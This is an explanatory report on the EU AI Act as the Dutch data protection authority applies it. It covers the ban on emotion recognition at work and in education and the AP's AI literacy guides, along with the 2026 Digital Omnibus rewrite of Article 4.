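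A fatigue camera does not need the safety exception, because fatigue is not an emotion under the Act. Boredom is less certain, because the recitals do not list it, but the emotions they do list, such as anger, shame and amusement, are only examples. A fatigue camera and a boredom camera might record the same drooping eyelids and differ only in what they infer from them. A company could try to avoid the ban by relabelling boredom as "low alertness". A regulator would then have to look at what the system was trained to detect and what the employer does with the result.

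In 2017, before the ban, a business school in Paris used eye-tracking and facial expression software on students in online classes, according to EPIC. When the software classified a student as inattentive, it notified the student and the professor. A school that inferred boredom from students' faces today would probably break ban F. Software that only recorded where students were looking would be easier to defend. Stress is harder to classify than either because it is both physical and emotional, and respondents had asked the AP about this.

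### Why job applicants count

The ban protects job applicants as well as employees. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the Commission's guidelines define the workplace to cover the whole period from recruitment to dismissal, whether in a building or online. The Act's recitals justify the ban partly by the imbalance of power at work, which is at least as large before someone is hired, since an applicant who refuses a video interview may lose the chance of a job. If the ban covered only employees, an employer could analyse applicants' emotions until the day before they signed a contract.

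In its February 2026 report, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) described video interviews by virtual recruiters, but none of the report's eleven key messages mentions emotion recognition. The messages on recruitment cover systems that are high-risk but legal. Providers will have to show that these systems help select the most suitable candidate and do not discriminate, and be able to explain to candidates how the system reached its result. The AP expected these requirements to apply in 2026 or 2027, depending on the European negotiations.

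The AP found that explanations were often inadequate. Some employers use games to make a first selection of candidates, and outsiders cannot see how some online assessments predict whether someone suits the job. In one assessment, the employer received more detailed information than the candidate, which the AP considered hard to reconcile with the right to an explanation.

This also makes ban F harder to enforce. A virtual recruiter that scores enthusiasm from a candidate's voice very probably breaks the ban, while one that scores the written transcript of the interview is high-risk, but the two interviews could look identical to the candidate. The AP planned to learn more in 2026 about the systems on the market, because there was little public information about which employers used which ones.

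### Emotion recognition outside work and education

The AP then turned to uses that ban F does not cover. From 18 April to 6 May 2025, it held a consultation on emotion recognition in settings including consumer devices and customer service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority opened consultation on societal use of emotion Artificial Intelligence*. It planned to use the replies in the next edition of its half-yearly report, which came out on 15 July. The AP called the technology "dubious and risky" and wanted strict regulation, according to MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025).

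The AP looked at customer services that analyse callers' voices, wearables such as smartwatches that measure stress, and language models that respond to a user's emotions. According to Security Management, the AP found it was not always clear how the systems recognised emotions or whether the results were reliable. People did not always know that a system was analysing their emotions or which data it used. The AP saw risks of discrimination and of restrictions on people's autonomy and dignity.

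The AP's scientific objection was close to the one EPIC and Amnesty had made. Wolfsen, then the AP's chair, said that people do not all experience an emotion in the same way, let alone in a way that biometric data can measure. How people feel, express and name emotions varies between cultures and between individuals, for instance by age. A fast heartbeat does not always mean fear, and a loud voice does not always mean anger. A customer who is hard of hearing might speak loudly for the whole call and end up on record as aggressive.

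This objection applies best to voices and wearables. A chatbot that infers sadness from typed words uses no biometric data, so Wolfsen's examples do not show that it gets the emotion wrong. It also falls outside the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, so it is neither banned under F nor high-risk on that ground. If the chatbot analyses the user's voice, both the objection and the definition apply.

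The case for allowing these uses is that they might help people. Customer service software that detects distress could pass the caller to an experienced employee, and a chatbot could give more empathetic replies. Someone who buys a smartwatch to monitor their own stress has chosen to do so and can take it off. Mistakes may also matter less than at work, where an employee could lose a promotion. A caller wrongly labelled as angry might only get a more careful answer.

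Wolfsen did not dispute that such benefits were possible. He argued that emotions are closely tied to human autonomy, so organisations should try to recognise them only with great care and reliable technology, and he said this often did not happen. He also considered it an ethical question whether society should accept the technology at all. He wanted a public, democratic decision on whether to use these systems and, if so, in what form and for what purpose. His position is more cautious than EPIC's or Amnesty's, and it leaves the decision on a wider ban to legislators. Until they decide, a company that analyses its customers' voices must still comply with the GDPR, which the AP can enforce.

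## What does the AP expect organisations to do about AI literacy?

The AP considers AI literacy preventive because people who understand a system help their organisation comply with the rest of the AI Act. For example, an employer can avoid breaching ban F only if someone on its staff understands what its recruitment software infers from a candidate's face or voice. In 2025 the AP published two guides on meeting the literacy duty in Article 4. The EU rewrote that article in July 2026, so both guides now describe a stricter duty than the one in force.

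### What Article 4 leaves open

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the AI Act's full definition of AI literacy, which also includes people affected by AI, such as job applicants. But Article 4 does not require anyone to train them.

Article 4 does not prescribe a curriculum, minimum training hours, a test or a certificate. The law firm CMS pointed this out in *The EU AI Act's ten key points of AI literacy* and suggested the AP's first guide as a resource for organisations anywhere in the EU.

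In that guide, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote that organisations need maturity and creativity to meet such an open-ended duty. The riskier the system, the more literacy its users need. The AP also took into account each person's role and the organisation's resources, so it expected more of large organisations than of small ones. Employees who work with a system must know its risks and how it works. Their colleagues need only know that the organisation uses it and why, which helps a complaints handler or a communications adviser, for instance, do their job properly.

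### The four steps of the action plan

The first guide bears the date February 2025, although the AP later gave January as the month in which it published the plan. Its core is a multi-year action plan with four steps:

- **Identification (*identificeren*)** produces an inventory of the organisation's AI systems, their risks and opportunities, and the people who work with them. The record of data processing that organisations keep under the GDPR can serve as a starting point. A staff survey establishes what people already know.
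- **Goal setting (*doel bepalen*)** produces measurable goals, starting with the riskiest systems, and an overview of the knowledge and tools each role requires. The organisation also decides who is responsible for what.
- **Implementation (*uitvoeren*)** produces training and a document on how the organisation deals with AI. Large organisations in particular can appoint an AI officer, so that the work does not fall between departments.
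- **Evaluation (*evalueren*)** produces progress reports, audits or a repeat of the survey, which the organisation uses to set new goals.

The AP also wanted the board to adopt the plan, give it a budget, assign responsibility for it and set dates for reporting on progress. It described the plan as a first structure, not an exhaustive checklist.

The order of the steps matters because an organisation that starts by buying a course for everyone has skipped the first two and cannot know whether the course covers the systems its staff use.

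### What organisations told the AP

In April 2025 the AP called for input on how organisations were approaching AI literacy. It discussed the first replies at a seminar in June and published them on 27 June, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *First results call for AI literacy* (2025). The AP included further results in its second guide, *Building AI literacy* (2025), which came out on 23 October, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority publishes AI literacy implementation guide*. The guide gives percentages but not the number of respondents or a breakdown by type of organisation.

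Most respondents were still at an early stage. Generative AI was spreading in education and services, for example in chatbots that answer students or clients. Some organisations held back, possibly because they feared losing control over what employees did with AI. Work on AI literacy often started with one interested employee who read up on the subject and alerted colleagues or managers. The AP valued this but thought it would not last without direction from management.

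The Dutch edition, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (2025), appears to report that 54% of respondents said AI literacy was on their leadership's agenda. Fewer than half gave a clear yes when the AP asked whether they tracked literacy, and the AP described those that did as a small part. Organisations were still experimenting with ways to measure what their staff knew.

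The AP concluded that work on AI literacy was developing more slowly than AI itself. One round of replies cannot measure speed, but the conclusion is plausible. The AP assumed that many respondents were front-runners, and if even they had only just started, other organisations were probably further behind. To follow progress, it planned a targeted survey of Dutch organisations and a second seminar in 2026. Whether it has published any survey results is unconfirmed.

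The Dutch consultancy PBLQ (2025) also found organisations struggling with AI literacy. It spoke to nine for a white paper that ends by appealing to policymakers to tackle the difficulties those organisations faced.

### What the second guide adds

The second guide keeps the four steps but is firmer in tone. The AP offered points to consider in the first guide, but in the second it "expects" organisations to have an overview of their systems, risks and staff knowledge, and to put literacy on the board's agenda. Board members must also know enough about how AI works. The AP also wanted more attention to literacy where a system acts more autonomously, and a working culture in which people dare to ask questions and learn from mistakes.

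The AP counted the staff of a contractor, service provider or client among the people who use AI on an organisation's behalf. If a municipality hires a call centre whose agents use the municipality's chatbot to answer residents, the municipality has to think about those agents' AI literacy too. A contractor that chooses and runs its own AI tools is probably a deployer itself, with its own AI literacy duty.

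The AP based most of its explanation of the legal duty on questions and answers that the European Commission published in mid-2025. An organisation must at least know which AI systems it develops or uses, whether it is a provider or a deployer, and what the risks are. It should keep internal records of its approach and progress, but does not have to measure each person's level of AI literacy or obtain certificates. The duty covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones.

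The Commission also explained that poor literacy could count against an organisation if something goes wrong, because a supervisor may consider whether a lack of training or guidance caused the problem. For example, if staff at a benefits office stopped payments because they mistook a risk score for proof of fraud, the office would have to account for both the wrong decisions and its failure to explain the score to them.

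### An example: the admissions test

The second guide describes only one role, an employee who develops an AI system and understands the technology but may know less about its ethical consequences. The first guide gives a more detailed example, in which a university's HR staff use an online assessment that profiles applicants to a prestigious programme. The example below combines the two, and its details are invented.

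Suppose an HR recruiter uses the scores to shortlist applicants, a manager decides whether the university keeps using the assessment, and a developer maintains it.

In the identification step, a project manager lists the assessment as a system with serious consequences, because a wrong score can deny someone a place. She discovers that an outside agency also uses the scores to screen foreign applicants. A survey shows that the recruiter believes a score of 70 means a 70% chance of graduating, when the scores only rank applicants against each other.

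**Goal setting.** The three employees start with different knowledge, so the university gives them different goals.

| Role | Already knows | Has to learn | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Admission rules and applicants' files | What the score means and when to overrule it | Give a reason besides the score for every rejection |
| Manager | Budgets and university policy | What errors do to applicants and which uses are illegal | Decide each year, on the basis of errors and complaints, whether to continue |
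| Developer | How the model works | How a technical choice can disadvantage a group | Compare results between groups before every update |

In the implementation step, the recruiter practises on old files, some with deliberately wrong scores, and the agency's staff take the same course. The developer sits in on an admissions meeting to see how people use the scores. The manager learns enough about the bans to turn down a supplier who offers to score applicants' enthusiasm on video, which ban F prohibits.

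**Evaluation.** After one admissions round, the university finds that its recruiters followed the score in all 800 files. Although everyone attended the course, it may have had no effect. The university therefore sets a new goal, such as having a second recruiter assess a sample of files without seeing the score.

### Is the duty too vague?

Critics worry that a duty with so little content encourages box-ticking. An organisation could send everyone a half-hour online course, save the attendance list and call its staff AI literate. The concern also came up at a session led by Niels Kohnstamm, a senior adviser at the AP. Participants heard that without clear frameworks, literacy could become just a list to tick off, according to *Break-out sessie*, a report by ECP, a Dutch platform for the information society.

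The advice at the session was to make AI literacy part of the organisation's culture and to involve directors, employees, HR, the works council and suppliers. Organisations could start small, for instance with an annual plan. In its guides, the AP also argued that no single set of measures suits everyone and that organisations are best placed to judge what they need.

The Dutch interior ministry was more definite in its *AI-verordening Blauwdruk Geletterdheidsprogramma*, a model programme written for the original Article 4. The ministry said that a single course on the opportunities and risks of AI, or training in writing prompts, was not enough. It wanted a continuous programme about the systems the organisation uses, for everyone who deals with them.

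The AP's answer addresses only part of the objection. A university that checks whether recruiters ever overrule a score will notice if a course is useless, which an attendance list wouldn't show. But the plan produces inventories, dashboards and reports, which an organisation can fill in without teaching anyone much. The AP also never said how much literacy is enough. A more exact standard would have helped organisations that wanted certainty, but it would have been easier to satisfy on paper.

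### How the Digital Omnibus changed Article 4

The original Article 4 required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a provision that the Commission and the member states "shall encourage providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures", according to William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025). Inside Privacy's *European Commission's Proposal to Revise the EU's AI Rules* explains that the Commission considered literacy a "strategic priority" but thought the duty could be hard to carry out, especially for smaller companies.

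The burden was arguably lighter than this suggests. In a paper for the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch government described the original duty as an obligation to make an effort, meaning an organisation had to try seriously but did not have to succeed with every employee. Members of one parliamentary group worried about losing even this limited duty. They told the minister that companies and governments should share responsibility for literacy (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

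Data protection authorities also opposed the proposal. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the AP and its counterparts, adopted a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue Joint Opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* dates it to 20 January 2026. The two bodies wanted providers and deployers to remain responsible for ensuring AI literacy among their staff. The EDPB said any new task for governments should complement that duty, not replace it.

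The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 13 March. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* that it largely kept the Commission's proposal, and she does not list literacy among the changes. The European Parliament took the opposite position on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45. According to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, it wanted organisations to remain responsible for improving their staff's literacy, with help from governments, for example through public-private partnerships.

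Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The result on literacy is close to Parliament's position. The new Article 4, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their ..." and of others who operate AI on their behalf. A new sentence adds that the obligation "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level" of literacy for any individual. The Commission and the member states must support these efforts, particularly those of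 smaller companies. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

The data protection authorities therefore got half of what they asked for. Organisations kept a duty of their own, but its aim is no longer a sufficient level of AI literacy. The legislators explained in the recitals that a strict duty did not suit every type of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

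The same regulation added two bans to Article 5. They cover AI that makes realistic intimate images or similar material of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

### What organisations must do now

AI literacy is still mandatory, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) emphasises. AI Campus offers AI courses and so has an interest in the duty, but the legal text supports its reading. An organisation that uses AI and does nothing to develop its staff's AI literacy breaks Article 4, even though no Dutch authority can enforce it yet.

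The measures must still suit the people who operate the system, the setting and those affected, so the university would find it hard to defend giving its recruiter, manager and developer the same general course. But if the recruiter takes a suitable course and still misunderstands the score, the university has not broken Article 4 for that reason alone. An organisation that offers a short, superficial course falls between these cases. Under the old text, a supervisor could have asked whether the course led to sufficient literacy. Now the supervisor must ask whether it genuinely supports the development of literacy, which is an easier test to meet.

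The AP wrote both guides for the old text, and not everything in them about the law still holds.

| What the AP wrote in 2025 | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|
| Organisations must ensure sufficient AI literacy | No, they must take measures to support its development |
| The duty covers all AI systems | Yes |
| It extends to contractors and others who use AI on the organisation's behalf | Yes |
| Organisations need not test individuals or obtain certificates | Yes, and the new sentence on individual levels reinforces it |
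| Organisations should keep records of their approach | As advice, since neither version of Article 4 mentions records |
| Poor literacy can count in the assessment of an incident | Probably, if the organisation took no suitable measures |
| Deployers of high-risk AI must have skilled people oversee it | Yes, but from a later date |

The last row concerns a separate, stricter duty. The Omnibus postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Parliament and the Council had both proposed 2 December 2027 as the new start date for stand-alone systems in areas such as education and employment. From then on, the university will need someone with the competence, training and support to oversee its admissions test, regardless of what Article 4 requires of its other staff.

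The four-step plan was never binding, so the amendment does not make it less useful. An organisation that follows it will very probably satisfy the new Article 4. A small company with one low-risk chatbot could do much less, such as telling employees what the chatbot gets wrong, which data they must not enter and whom they can ask for help. The Commission's practical examples should show the minimum needed to comply.
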